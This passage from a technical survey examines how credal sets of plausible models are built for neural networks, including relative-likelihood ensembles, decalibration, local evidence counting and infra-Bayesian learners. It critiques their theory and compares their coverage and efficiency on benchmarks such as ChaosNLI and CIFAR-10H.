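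A large enough neural network behaves in the same way. Suppose it can fit any labels on the n training inputs plus one new input. That is, for any choice of those n + 1 labels and any ε above zero, some setting of the weights gives every label a probability of at least 1 − ε. Take the real training labels and add any answer for the new input. The network that fits this combination gives the training data a likelihood of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. No model's likelihood can exceed 1, so

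γ(this network) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With 1,000 training examples and ε = 0.00001, the relative likelihood is at least 0.99. So even a threshold of 0.99 keeps one network that gives heads a probability of 99.999% and another that gives tails the same probability. Since ε can be as small as we like, the closed, convex set is the whole interval [0, 1], or the whole simplex if there are more than two answers. Raising α does not narrow the set, and neither does adding data, as long as the network can still fit any labels for all the examples. A system that abstained whenever its exact set was wide would abstain on every new input.

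The assumption is realistic. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the classifiers learned them almost perfectly.

When the model class is rich enough to memorise the data, the true model may not be among the plausible ones. For 1,000 coins tossed once each, a model that memorises every result has a likelihood of 1, while the true model has a likelihood of about 10⁻²¹⁷ because it treats the results as partly random. The interval contains the true probability only because other plausible models happen to predict it.

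### Where the width comes from

Published credal methods for neural networks do not return [0, 1] for every new input, so something other than the likelihood must be ruling models out. Suppose the data fix the probability of heads at 0.9 for one input, and there are no data at a second input one unit away. If the log-odds can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the interval at the second input is 0.77 to 0.96. If they can change by 4, it is 0.14 to 0.998. All these models fit the data equally well, so the width of the interval depends on the limit on how quickly predictions can change, and the choice of α makes no difference.

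Such a limit is usually implicit in a neural network. It results from the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and length of training, which make some functions easy to reach and others practically unreachable. For example, a network that matches similar networks everywhere except for a spike at one new input may fit the data perfectly, but ordinary training is unlikely to find it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave early evidence that the same training procedure can produce meaningfully different models. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test data but behaved differently under harder conditions, such as on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. The paper calls this underspecification. Changing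 the seed explores only a small part of the model class, so the differences they found are a lower bound on how much equally good networks can disagree.

Models trained from different seeds can also disagree too little. In *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) trained classifiers on two crescent-shaped groups of points. An ensemble was extremely certain far from both groups, although the data did not justify that certainty. This agrees with Young's proof about ensembles on unfamiliar inputs.

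Sluijterman and colleagues instead searched for disagreement directly. For each new input, they retrained a copy of the trained network to keep its predictions on the training data while moving its prediction at the new input toward 1. They did the same toward 0, then tested which predictions in between still fit the data well enough. Far from the data, their intervals reached [0, 1]. The argument about flexible classes implies [0, 1] near the data too, but their intervals were narrower there because they count only networks that a given training procedure can reach. They present this as an advantage because the interval then reflects the training time, architecture and regularisation.

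The width of a useful credal set from a large network depends on how the developer searched for and trained the models, as well as on the likelihood criterion. This dependence is a limitation because it weakens the argument that credal sets avoid the need for a prior. A developer who decides when to stop training also decides which functions count as possible, much as a Bayesian does by choosing a prior, but the developer's decision is harder to inspect.

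### Why Wilks' theorem fails for neural networks

Neural networks usually have many weight settings that make identical predictions, which violates the conditions under which Wilks' theorem would give α a meaning. Suppose the true function needs three hidden units and the network has four. If the fourth unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without affecting a prediction. The true function then corresponds to a surface of weight settings instead of one point. The likelihood is flat along this surface, so the parabola that Wilks' theorem uses to approximate the log-likelihood is the wrong shape. Statisticians call such models singular.

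*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) shows that standard networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have such flat directions at all nontrivial weight settings. Some are harmless. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it doesn't change the network's output, and describing the weights differently would remove the duplication. A spare unit is more harmful because it can fit noise. For each setting of its input weights, its output will match the noise in the training labels a little by chance, and maximum likelihood estimation selects the setting with the best match.

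The statistic −2 log γ(h*) then behaves like the largest of many squared normal variables, not just one. If a spare unit had ten independent ways to fit noise, a threshold of 0.15 would keep the true model in only about 60% of samples, and 95% coverage would require a threshold near 0.02. In a real network, the ways to fit noise overlap and form a continuum. Rynkiewicz derived the limiting distribution for networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, and it is not chi-squared. He also cites a result by Kenji Fukumizu that, with unbounded weights, the statistic can grow at least as fast as log n. In that case the true model's relative likelihood tends to zero, and any fixed threshold α eventually excludes it.

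Mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups, have the same problem. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) notes that researchers often assume a bounded, closed range of parameters to stop the statistic from diverging. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review of cases in which Wilks' theorem can fail, describes two other remedies. Adding a suitable penalty to the likelihood restores the chi-squared limit in some cases, and simulating data from the fitted model gives an estimate of the statistic's distribution. Simulation would take a lot of computation for a large network, since every simulated dataset would need its own training run.

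The review also covers models whose number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose a laboratory measures each of 100 objects twice with an instrument whose error variance is unknown. The class has one parameter for the error variance and one for the size of each object. Each pair of measurements is used to estimate both the object's size and the error, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance tends to half the true value. With 100 objects, the true variance has a relative profile likelihood of about four in a billion. A rich model class can therefore give a narrow set that excludes the true value, even when the class is correct.

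Sluijterman and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the chi-squared distribution still applies to a single prediction of a neural network. One assumption, which failed in the simulation with the oscillating curve, is that the true function is among the networks that training can reach. They acknowledge that the intervals may have the wrong coverage if the assumptions don't hold, but they expect the intervals to still widen in the right places.

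### Enlarging the class

The natural fix for a class that is too narrow is to enlarge it. Kato and colleagues recommend nested classes, in which each contains the one before. Adding models to a class cannot move the best available model further from the truth, but replacing the class with a different one of similar size can. However, a larger class needs more data to single out a good model. Kato and colleagues propose choosing the size that best balances these two sources of error, but say it is not yet clear whether anyone can estimate them in practice.

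For the coins, the right size is one probability per colour, and comparing likelihoods on fresh tosses would reveal it. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, but Kato and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't settle the choice of size. The theorem behind that claim does not guarantee that training will find the right function, and the network may need exponentially many hidden units.

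The reply is also limited for any program that is part of the world it models. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a class containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than the program.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Appel and Kosoy let each hypothesis describe only part of the world. In one of their examples, a household robot can use ordinary probabilities to give a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. It describes people's behaviour with a set of probability distributions, without specifying which one applies or how that might change.

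This is the main idea of infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (Appel and Kosoy), illustrates it with the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0. The hypothesis can be true and useful even if the remaining bits are too complicated for any model in the class. Averaging over all possible values of those bits would turn the hypothesis back into a single distribution. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy objects that it is unclear what such an average would be in infinite-dimensional spaces.

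A program that cannot use colour could describe the red and blue coins with the hypothesis that, on each toss, the probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8. This is true of every coin, whereas no single fixed probability is. The interval also need not narrow as data accumulate, because its width reflects what the hypothesis leaves unspecified rather than too few tosses.

In the formal version, a program repeatedly chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward. A hypothesis M assigns each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. In each round, the environment may use any distribution in the set, even one chosen to exploit the program's past behaviour. The value of the hypothesis is the best reward that an action can guarantee:

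value(M) = max over actions a of (min over p in M(a) of the expected reward)

This is the Γ-maximin rule. If M is true, the program's regret after T rounds is

regret = T · value(M) − expected total reward

A good learner keeps the regret growing more slowly than T for every hypothesis in its class, so its average reward approaches or exceeds the guaranteed value. It does not need to identify the true hypothesis. Several can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that the learner will do at least about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees.

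A weak hypothesis gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose the program scores 1 for each toss it calls correctly. Under the hypothesis that the probability of heads lies in [0.2, 0.8], always calling heads guarantees an expected score of 0.2 per toss. Calling at random guarantees 0.5, which is the best possible guarantee under this hypothesis. A program that used the colours would score 0.8 on average.

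### Updating and computing with partial hypotheses

Combining worst-case decisions with new evidence is harder than it looks. In an example by Diffractor and Vanessa, a program observes a fair coin flip and then outputs "heads" or "tails", without being told which of two environments it is in. In environment A, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In environment B, it earns 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for answering "tails" and 0 for answering "heads".

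Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the program then considers only what can still happen, either answer could earn 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it has to keep track of what it would have earned in each environment if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesianism records this as an extra number with each distribution, which makes its hypotheses more general than credal sets.

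Computation is the larger obstacle. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for a class in which linear equations define the credal sets. Appel and Kosoy improved the bounds, with regret growing roughly as √T, but did not give an efficient algorithm.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a tractable algorithm for a special case, in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball. The algorithm keeps a record of which average outcomes have proved possible. It chooses the action with the best worst-case reward, allowing for outcomes outside the record at a penalty, and repeats that action until the average outcome is too far from the record. It then extends the record, which happens only about log T times in T rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped by reducing the regret, the total shortfall in reward, from roughly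 T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this cuts the average shortfall per round from 0.01 to 0.001.

Small changes, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, make the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. The problem is tractable when there are finitely many actions, though the regret then grows with the square root of the number of actions.

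*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and tests it on a gambling machine with two levers. One lever paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent assigned probabilities to which lever was better, but not to whether the world was risky.

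When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky. But a Bayesian agent with the correct belief performed exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times, while a Bayesian agent with the correct belief had a regret of 0.4. The method therefore protects against a badly wrong prior, but it leads to much higher regret than a correct prior when risky worlds are rare.

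Infra-Bayesianism does not yet scale to large learned systems. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built handles only small sets of hypotheses and has no neural network, and its regret still grows in proportion to T. Developers of large systems have in effect chosen to enlarge the model class, so the width of a credal set depends on training. For language models tuned on people's preferences, it is not even obvious which likelihood to use. Checking a system's predictions against held-out labels requires neither a correct model class nor an exact search of it, so this approach can be used on a large network.

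## Algorithms that approximate the plausible set for neural networks

For a large network, the plausible models can together predict almost anything at a new input, so an algorithm that found all of them would return [0, 1] every time. Practical algorithms search only part of the model class. A narrow interval can therefore mean either that the data determine the prediction or that the search missed plausible models with different predictions.

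### An ensemble stopped at different likelihoods

A simple way to search for plausible models is to train several networks from different random starting weights. Löhr and colleagues argue that fully trained networks tend to cluster around the maximum-likelihood model, so they represent the plausible set badly unless α is close to 1. Their relative-likelihood ensemble instead uses networks whose relative likelihoods are spread from α to 1.

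The developer first trains one network as well as possible and treats it as the maximum-likelihood model. Its likelihood is the denominator for all the other networks. In the main experiments the ensemble has M = 20 members. The reference network is one of them, and the other 19 have evenly spaced targets:

τᵢ = α + i · (1 − α)/(M − 1), for i = 0, 1, …, M − 2

With α = 0.2, the targets are 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and so on up to 0.96. Each member trains from scratch until its relative likelihood reaches its target. The final prediction is the box credal set of the members' predictions.

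The starting weights matter too. A network's last layer computes a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With ordinary random weights, each network's logits start out similar, so every untrained network predicts a nearly uniform distribution. The ensemble's credal set is then a small region in the centre of the probability simplex. A set this small would suit a coin known to be fair, but networks that have learned nothing should have a large one. Training enlarges the set at first, even though the networks are learning.

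Löhr and colleagues reverse this with an initialization procedure called ToBias. It sets the constant term in one answer's logit to 100, so the network initially gives that answer a probability close to 1 at every input. The first member starts at the first answer, the second at the second, and so on, returning to the first when the answers run out. The untrained ensemble therefore covers the corners of the simplex, so its box is the whole simplex, and training shrinks the box.

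They tested these choices on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people chose one of three labels for how each pair of sentences was related. Two or three members were too few to cover the triangle even at α = 0, and adding members beyond about 20 made little difference. Starting constants well below 100 lowered coverage. With a constant of 500, the sets were larger for high values of α than for low ones, perhaps because some members never reached their targets. In theory, raising α can never widen the set, but here each value of α has its own separately trained ensemble, so one ensemble's box need not lie inside another's.

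The algorithm searches networks at different stages of training. It does not look for networks that fit the data as well as the reference but disagree with it at a particular new input, although an answer is undetermined when such networks exist. Sluijterman and colleagues looked for them by retraining a copy of the network for every new input, which is much slower. The different starting answers may help the ensemble find some such networks by chance. But if training removes the starting bias by lowering the constant term, the bias falls at every input, and the members can stop disagreeing even about images unlike any they trained on.

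By contrast, the interval can be too wide for familiar inputs because some members stopped training early. Such a member may give the correct label for an easy photograph a low probability, even though the data clearly support that label. Whether the member should count as plausible depends on what α measures.

### What a threshold of 0.2 allows

Löhr and colleagues define relative likelihood using the total likelihood of all the training labels. One of their datasets is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all small photographs in ten classes. If a member's total likelihood is 0.2 times that of the reference, its total log-likelihood is lower by log 5, or about 1.61. This is an average difference of only about 0.00003 per training image.

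The reported accuracies are hard to reconcile with such a tiny gap. The reference network classifies 93.5% of the test images correctly, but in the ensemble with α = 0.2, the member with the lowest target classifies only 49.0% correctly.

The two facts don't strictly contradict each other, because a network could memorise its training labels and still do badly on new images. But test accuracy in this ensemble climbs steadily with the target, from 49.0% at the lowest to 90.3% at the highest, as one would expect of networks stopped at successive points in ordinary training. If the targets were measured on the total likelihood, the stopping rule would also need implausible precision, because the targets 0.20 and 0.24 would differ by 0.000004 per image, far less than a single training step would normally change early in training.

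The figures make much more sense if the algorithm compares the average log-likelihood per image:

exp(member's average log-likelihood − reference's average log-likelihood) = τ

A target of 0.2 then allows a fall of 1.61 for each image. If the reference fits its training images almost perfectly, such a member typically gives the right label a probability of about 0.2, twice the 0.1 that it would get from an even guess among ten classes. An accuracy near one half is unsurprising for such a network. The other ensembles follow the same pattern:

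| Threshold α | Allowed fall per image, if α applies to the total | Allowed fall per image, if α applies to the average | Test accuracy of the member with the lowest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00003 | 1.61 | 0.490 |
| 0.4 | 0.00002 | 0.92 | 0.711 |
| 0.6 | 0.00001 | 0.51 | 0.792 |
| 0.8 | 0.000004 | 0.22 | 0.860 |
| 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.898 |

These accuracies suggest that the algorithm uses averages, although the written definition uses the total. If so, the usual statistical justifications for α, Wilks' theorem and Royall's benchmarks, do not apply. An average ratio of 0.2 over 50,000 images corresponds to a total ratio of 0.2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁴⁹.

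A threshold on the average likelihood also ignores the amount of data. For a coin, a threshold on the total likelihood keeps a bias h if KL(ĥ‖h) ≤ log(1/α)/n, while a threshold on the average keeps it if KL(ĥ‖h) ≤ log(1/α). If 60% of tosses land heads and α is 0.9, the interval from the total criterion narrows as tosses accumulate. The average criterion gives 0.37 to 0.80 after both ten tosses and a million, so a user cannot tell from that interval whether the data are scarce.

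The average criterion does have an advantage when the model class is too narrow. In the example of the red and blue coins, the total criterion gave a tiny interval around 0.5 for a program that ignored colour. But the average relative likelihood of a constant prediction of 0.2 is 0.8, however many tosses there are. A threshold of 0.8 on the average therefore keeps the interval at [0.2, 0.8], which contains the true values for both colours. Used this way, α sets how much worse than the best model a plausible model may fit. El-Yaniv and Wiener's margin on training error sets a similar limit, but they derived its size from a theorem, whereas a developer has to find a good α for the ensemble by testing.

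### Shifting the logits of a finished network

Training 20 networks is practical for a small image classifier but not for a very large model. Decalibration, the method of Hofman and colleagues, needs only one trained network. It does the opposite of calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to make them more accurate. Decalibration distorts the probabilities to find how far they can move before they fit the training data too poorly to be plausible.

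The algorithm picks one answer k and adds a constant t to its logit at every input:

pₖ(x; t) = exp(zₖ(x) + t) / [exp(zₖ(x) + t) + Σ_{j≠k} exp(zⱼ(x))]

This multiplies the odds of answer k by eᵗ. Let Nₖ be the number of training examples with label k. Some algebra gives the resulting change in the total log-likelihood:

Δℓₖ(t) = Nₖ · t − Σₙ log(1 − pₖ(xₙ) + pₖ(xₙ) · eᵗ)

where pₖ(xₙ) is the original probability of answer k for training example n. A positive shift improves the fit to examples labelled k and worsens the fit to the others. The shifted network counts as plausible as long as

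Δℓₖ(t) ≥ log α

so log α is a budget that the shift can use up.

The ends of the interval are easy to compute. In the formula for Δℓₖ, the first term is linear in t and the second is concave, so the plausible shifts form a single range from t⁻ to t⁺. Because pₖ(x; t) rises with t at every input, the lower probability is always at t⁻ and the upper probability at t⁺. A program can find t⁻ and t⁺ by bisection, repeatedly halving a range that contains the point where the budget runs out. If the training data contain no example of an answer, t can fall without limit, and the lower probability of that answer is 0.

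For each value of α, this takes two small optimisations per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10. The program does them once and reuses the shifts for every new input. The first implementation used a general-purpose optimiser. A purpose-built bisection solver later cut this step from days to minutes, according to the change log of *probly*, the software package by Hofman and colleagues.

Shifting several logits together would cover more models. The upper probability would still be easy to find, because the search for it would have a single peak. But the search for the lower probability can have several low points, and checking them all could take as much time as the method is meant to save. Hofman and colleagues therefore shift one logit at a time, which can make their intervals narrower than those from combined shifts.

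For the coin with six heads in ten tosses, a shift can turn the best estimate of 0.6 into any other bias between 0 and 1, so decalibration finds the exact interval, 0.30 to 0.85 at α = 0.15. For a neural network, it searches only a tiny part of the class, because every candidate keeps the original network's features and differs only by a constant added to one logit. It leaves out all networks that learned different features, and all those whose predictions match the original's on familiar inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones.

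Decalibration applies the same offsets to every input, so at a given α the original probabilities completely determine the credal set, regardless of how unfamiliar the input is. Suppose the plausible shifts can halve or double the odds of an answer. An original probability of 0.5 then becomes an interval from 0.33 to 0.67, and 0.9 becomes 0.82 to 0.95, whether a photograph resembles thousands in the training data or none of them. If a network gives 50% for both the well-tested coin and the coin that nobody has tossed, decalibration gives both the same interval, so it misses the distinction that motivated credal sets.

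The width depends on how closely the network fits its training data. Suppose each of ten classes has 5,000 training images, and the network gives every right label a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly. With α = 0.2, the plausible shifts can multiply or divide an answer's odds by about 1.75, so a new prediction of 50% becomes 36% to 64%. If the network gives every right label 0.99999 instead, the factor is about 34 and the interval is 3% to 97%. Near-certain predictions on the training images barely change under a shift, so much larger shifts stay within the budget. Training the network for more epochs on the same data could therefore widen the intervals.

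In these calculations, the budget of 1.61 covers all 50,000 images together, as the formula requires. If the relative-likelihood ensemble allows 1.61 for each image, then α = 0.2 sets very different thresholds in the two algorithms, and a developer cannot reuse a value that works well in one for the other.

### Decalibrating CLIP

Decalibration needs only a model's logits and some labelled data, so it works on models that a developer cannot retrain. Hofman and colleagues apply it to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a short description of each class. CLIP compares an image with every description, and the similarity scores serve as logits.

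CLIP's original training data are unavailable, so outside researchers can't compute its likelihood on them. Hofman and colleagues instead compute the likelihood on the target dataset, using the training images of CIFAR-10, and then make credal predictions for its test images. The set therefore contains shifts that the CIFAR-10 labels support, and its width doesn't reflect how much evidence CLIP's own training data provided about ships or cats. The method also needs labelled images from the task, whereas much of CLIP's appeal is that it can classify without them.

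Another problem is that CLIP is not the maximum-likelihood model for CIFAR-10. Suppose it gives "ship" too little probability, and raising the ship logit by 1 would fit the labels best. The log-likelihood is roughly a parabola near its peak, so a shift of about 2 fits about as well as no shift. With 50,000 labelled images the curve is steep, so the plausible shifts run from about 0 to about 2 for almost any α. Even α = 1, which should leave a single prediction, leaves most of this range. The interval therefore mainly measures CLIP's bias against ships. Dividing by the likelihood of the best shift instead of CLIP's would give a narrow interval around 1, which would correct the bias but show even less about what CLIP doesn't know.

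Hofman and colleagues acknowledge as another open problem that the predictions of models of this kind depend on the classes and the wording of the descriptions, both of which the user chooses at the time of use. A complete account of uncertainty would also cover these choices.

### Counting similar training examples

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr and colleagues criticise credal sets built from ensembles, including those from their own earlier method, because the width of these sets depends more on the training procedure than on the input. Their newer method makes the width depend on the number of training examples similar to the input.

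The program takes a trained network and removes its last layer. What remains turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the program stores these for every training example. For CIFAR-10 this means 45,000 examples with 512 numbers each. When a new input arrives, the program computes its features and gives each stored example a weight that falls with distance:

wᵢ = exp(−distanceᵢ² / 2σ²)

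An example with identical features counts as 1. The constant σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Löhr and colleagues set it to 0.55 times the median distance from a training example to its nearest neighbour. An example at that median distance therefore counts as 0.19, and one twice as far away counts as about 0.001.

Before measuring distances, the program rescales the features to even out their spread across directions. Full rescaling separates distant inputs more sharply but can make a few training examples the nearest neighbours of almost every input. The program therefore tries five strengths of rescaling and keeps the strongest at which neighbours still predict each other's labels well.

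Adding up the weights of the examples with label k gives the evidence eₖ for that answer, and adding up all the weights gives the total evidence e. The local best estimate is p̂ₖ = eₖ/e. Any other distribution p has a local relative likelihood of

Λ(p) = Πₖ (pₖ / p̂ₖ)^(eₖ) = exp(−e · KL(p̂‖p))

and counts as plausible if

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

This is the coin formula with evidence in place of tosses. The plausible distributions form a ball around p̂, measured in KL divergence, and log(1/α)/e is its radius. The table shows the effect of the evidence for α = 0.15 and for 0.95, a value that Löhr and colleagues use in their experiments:

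| Threshold α | Evidence e | Radius | Answer with 60% of the evidence | Answer with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0 to 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.0051 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.595 to 0.605 | 0 to 0.00005 |

An answer's upper probability stays above zero even if no nearby example has that answer, which matters if the answer would be a disaster. When an input is far from every training example, e is close to 0 and the set is nearly the whole simplex.

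The basic version can't reach a total evidence of 1,000, because it counts only the 200 nearest examples, each as at most 1. The radius therefore never falls below log(1/α)/200. At α = 0.15, an answer with 60% of the evidence gets a range no narrower than 0.53 to 0.67, however large the dataset. A compressed version can reach higher totals because it groups the training examples into clusters and counts all the examples in a cluster as if they were at its centre.

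This algorithm considers all the probability distributions at one input and judges each input separately, without searching other networks. It therefore ignores any information that distant examples could provide through a shared pattern. Unlike logistic regression in the chest-pain study, a local count would not use common combinations of symptoms to estimate probabilities for rare ones. Its wider interval for a rare combination is too cautious if the shared pattern is real, but safer if it is not.

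Judging inputs locally avoids the [0, 1] intervals that very flexible networks produce. A designer can read and adjust σ, which limits how quickly the probabilities can change, whereas the limits that training places on a network are hidden. The choice of σ still has a large effect. Doubling it would raise the weight of an example at the median nearest-neighbour distance from 0.19 to 0.66.

The method also depends on the quality of the features. In Young's toy problem, all the training inputs are of kind 0, so training doesn't force the features to distinguish kind 1 from kind 0. If they don't, a kind-1 input lands among thousands of kind-0 examples and gets a narrow interval around 0.5 instead of [0, 1]. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that the method's sensitivity to the features needs more study.

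The program also uses each training label twice, once to train the features and again to count the neighbours. Training tends to bring images with the same label together, including ambiguous ones whose labels the network has memorised. The labels of a new image's neighbours may therefore agree more than new labels for similar images would. Counting held-out examples instead would reduce this problem but leave less data for training. Since the weights are fractions of examples whose true probabilities differ slightly, the percentages from Wilks' theorem don't apply directly. Löhr and colleagues leave formal guarantees as an open question.

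The ball's centre is a vote among neighbours rather than the network's own prediction, so the network's prediction can fall outside the credal set. A system that shows users the network's prediction with the local interval would need a rule for handling conflicts between them.

### Other ways to build a credal set

Most competing methods have no likelihood threshold. As Löhr and colleagues describe them, the credal wrapper trains an ordinary ensemble and returns the box credal set of its predictions. Credal ensembling drops a chosen share of the members' predictions, those furthest from a central one such as the mean, and keeps every weighted average of the rest. This share is also called α, but it is unrelated to likelihood. An interval-output network gives a lower and an upper probability for each answer. In one version, training fits the upper probabilities to all the examples and the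 lower ones only to the half with the highest losses, but the two tend to converge, leaving nearly a single distribution. Methods based on sets of priors train several Bayesian networks, each with a different prior over its weights, and combine their predictions. The width of the resulting set shows how much the choice of prior matters, as in Zaffalon's naive credal classifier.

Sets of priors are expensive. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, explain that a developer may need a separate Bayesian calculation for each combination of prior and likelihood, and then has to average over the network's weights to make a prediction. They replace the Bayesian networks with evidential networks, which output a "virtual count" cₖ for each answer. The count is high where training examples with that label are dense in the network's feature space.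 Starting from one imaginary example of each answer, the prediction is

pₖ = (1 + cₖ) / Σⱼ (1 + cⱼ)

One method forms the credal set from every weighted average of the predictions of several neural networks, which can differ in architecture. A second method forms the set from a single network by allowing limited changes to its probabilities.

Virtual counts resemble the evidence in the local method, but in the method with several networks, a lack of evidence can make the credal set smaller instead of larger. Far from the training data, every count may be close to zero in every network. The formula then gives each answer the same probability in all of them, and the credal set shrinks to a single point at the centre of the simplex. For a question with two answers, this is the same prediction as for a coin that long testing has shown to be fair. The local method would return almost the whole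 simplex for the same input, because it uses the count to set the size of the set as well as its position.

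## Benchmark experiments: correctness, precision and unfamiliar inputs

Löhr and colleagues measured coverage on three datasets in which many people labelled the same item. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one short text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. CIFAR-10H adds about 51 labels from online workers to each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. In QualityMRI, several radiologists rated the quality of each of 310 magnetic resonance scans.

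The networks learned from single labels, as most deployed classifiers do. The researchers then checked whether the credal set for each test item contained the shares of the human votes. If 70 of 100 people chose "neither", 20 chose "entails" and 10 chose "contradicts", a box credal set passed only if its three intervals contained 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The relative-likelihood ensemble, whose 20 members stop training at different likelihoods, scored as follows:

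| Threshold α | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI efficiency | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.312 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.631 | 0.581 | 0.894 |
| 1.0 | 0.246 | 0.757 | 0.498 | 0.950 |

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and reduces efficiency, as expected from the theory. The loss is large on ChaosNLI, where an efficiency of 0.312 means that the intervals are 0.69 wide on average, so users can often learn little about which answer is likely from a set that passes the test. At α = 1.0 the average width falls to 0.24, but three in four sets miss the vote shares.

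The CIFAR-10 results look better partly because people agree more about photographs and fully trained networks classify them more accurately. Having ten possible answers also inflates the efficiency score. A set that ruled out eight answers and left the other two open, with intervals from 0 to 1, would have an efficiency of 0.8. At α = 0.2, the sets are slightly less precise than that on average.

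These results also show that α doesn't have its textbook meaning here. By Wilks' theorem, α = 0.2 should give coverage of about 80% for three answers and 5% for ten, but the measured values are 85% and 75%. The prediction for ten answers is so far off that the close match for three is probably a coincidence. At α = 1.0 only the maximum-likelihood model should remain, but the ensemble still contains 20 fully trained networks that disagree a little, so its sets still have some width. A developer who wants a particular coverage has to find the right α by testing.

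On QualityMRI, coverage falls from 0.796 at α = 0.2 to 0.500 at α = 1.0, while efficiency rises from 0.261 to 0.526. It's hard to conclude much from these results because the networks barely learned the task. The reference network for most thresholds was right about 60% of the time, while a network that always gave the more common rating was right 62% of the time.

### Rival methods and the shape of the set

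An ordinary ensemble does about as well as the relative-likelihood ensemble at the points where the two can be compared, and neither beats the other on both coverage and efficiency. The credal wrapper, which puts a box around the predictions of an ordinary ensemble of independently trained networks, had coverage of 0.453 and efficiency of 0.607 on ChaosNLI. The relative-likelihood ensemble at α = 0.8 had slightly lower coverage and slightly higher efficiency. On CIFAR-10, the wrapper had coverage of 0.450 and efficiency of 0.963, while the relative-likelihood ensemble at α = 1.0 had coverage of 0.498 and efficiency of 0.950.

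Developers can adjust the relative-likelihood ensemble, which gives it an advantage over the wrapper. Changing α can raise its coverage on ChaosNLI from 0.25 to 0.85 and beyond, while the wrapper offers one combination of coverage and efficiency per dataset. Other methods did worse. On CIFAR-10, Bayesian networks with different priors had coverage of 0.331 and efficiency of 0.871, and the relative-likelihood ensemble at α = 0.8 scored higher on both. The interval-output network had an efficiency of 0.999 but coverage of only 0.094, because its lower and upper probabilities were nearly equal.

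The shape of the set matters more than most of these differences. Credal ensembling can keep every member of an ordinary ensemble and return all the weighted averages of their predictions, called the convex hull. On CIFAR-10, the hull had a coverage of 0.000, while the box around a similar ensemble had 0.450. Both had an efficiency of 0.963, because efficiency depends only on the width of each answer's interval and the extra distributions in a box don't affect it.

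The gap was smaller on ChaosNLI, where the hull scored 0.298 and the box scored 0.453. QualityMRI has only two answers, so a hull and a box are the same interval, and the scores were close, at 0.329 and 0.355.

The score of exactly zero probably also has another cause. With about 51 votes spread over ten classes, most photographs have at least one class that nobody chose. A neural network with a softmax output gives every class a probability above zero, as does any weighted average of such networks. Strictly, then, neither a hull nor a box can contain vote shares that include a zero. Yet the box scored 0.450, which suggests that the researchers' program rounded small probabilities or allowed some tolerance when it checked the intervals. If so, part of the gap comes from how the two checks handle numbers close to zero.

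Vote shares are also noisy estimates of the true probabilities. Suppose 50% of all possible annotators would choose "neither" for a pair of texts, and a program returns the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. The interval is centred on the true value, but the share among 100 voters falls inside it only 73% of the time. A program that returned the exact true probabilities as a single point would almost always fail. Rare answers cause a similar problem, because a label that 1% of people would choose gets no votes from 51 people about 60% of the time. Measuring coverage against votes therefore penalises precise sets even when they contain the true probabilities.

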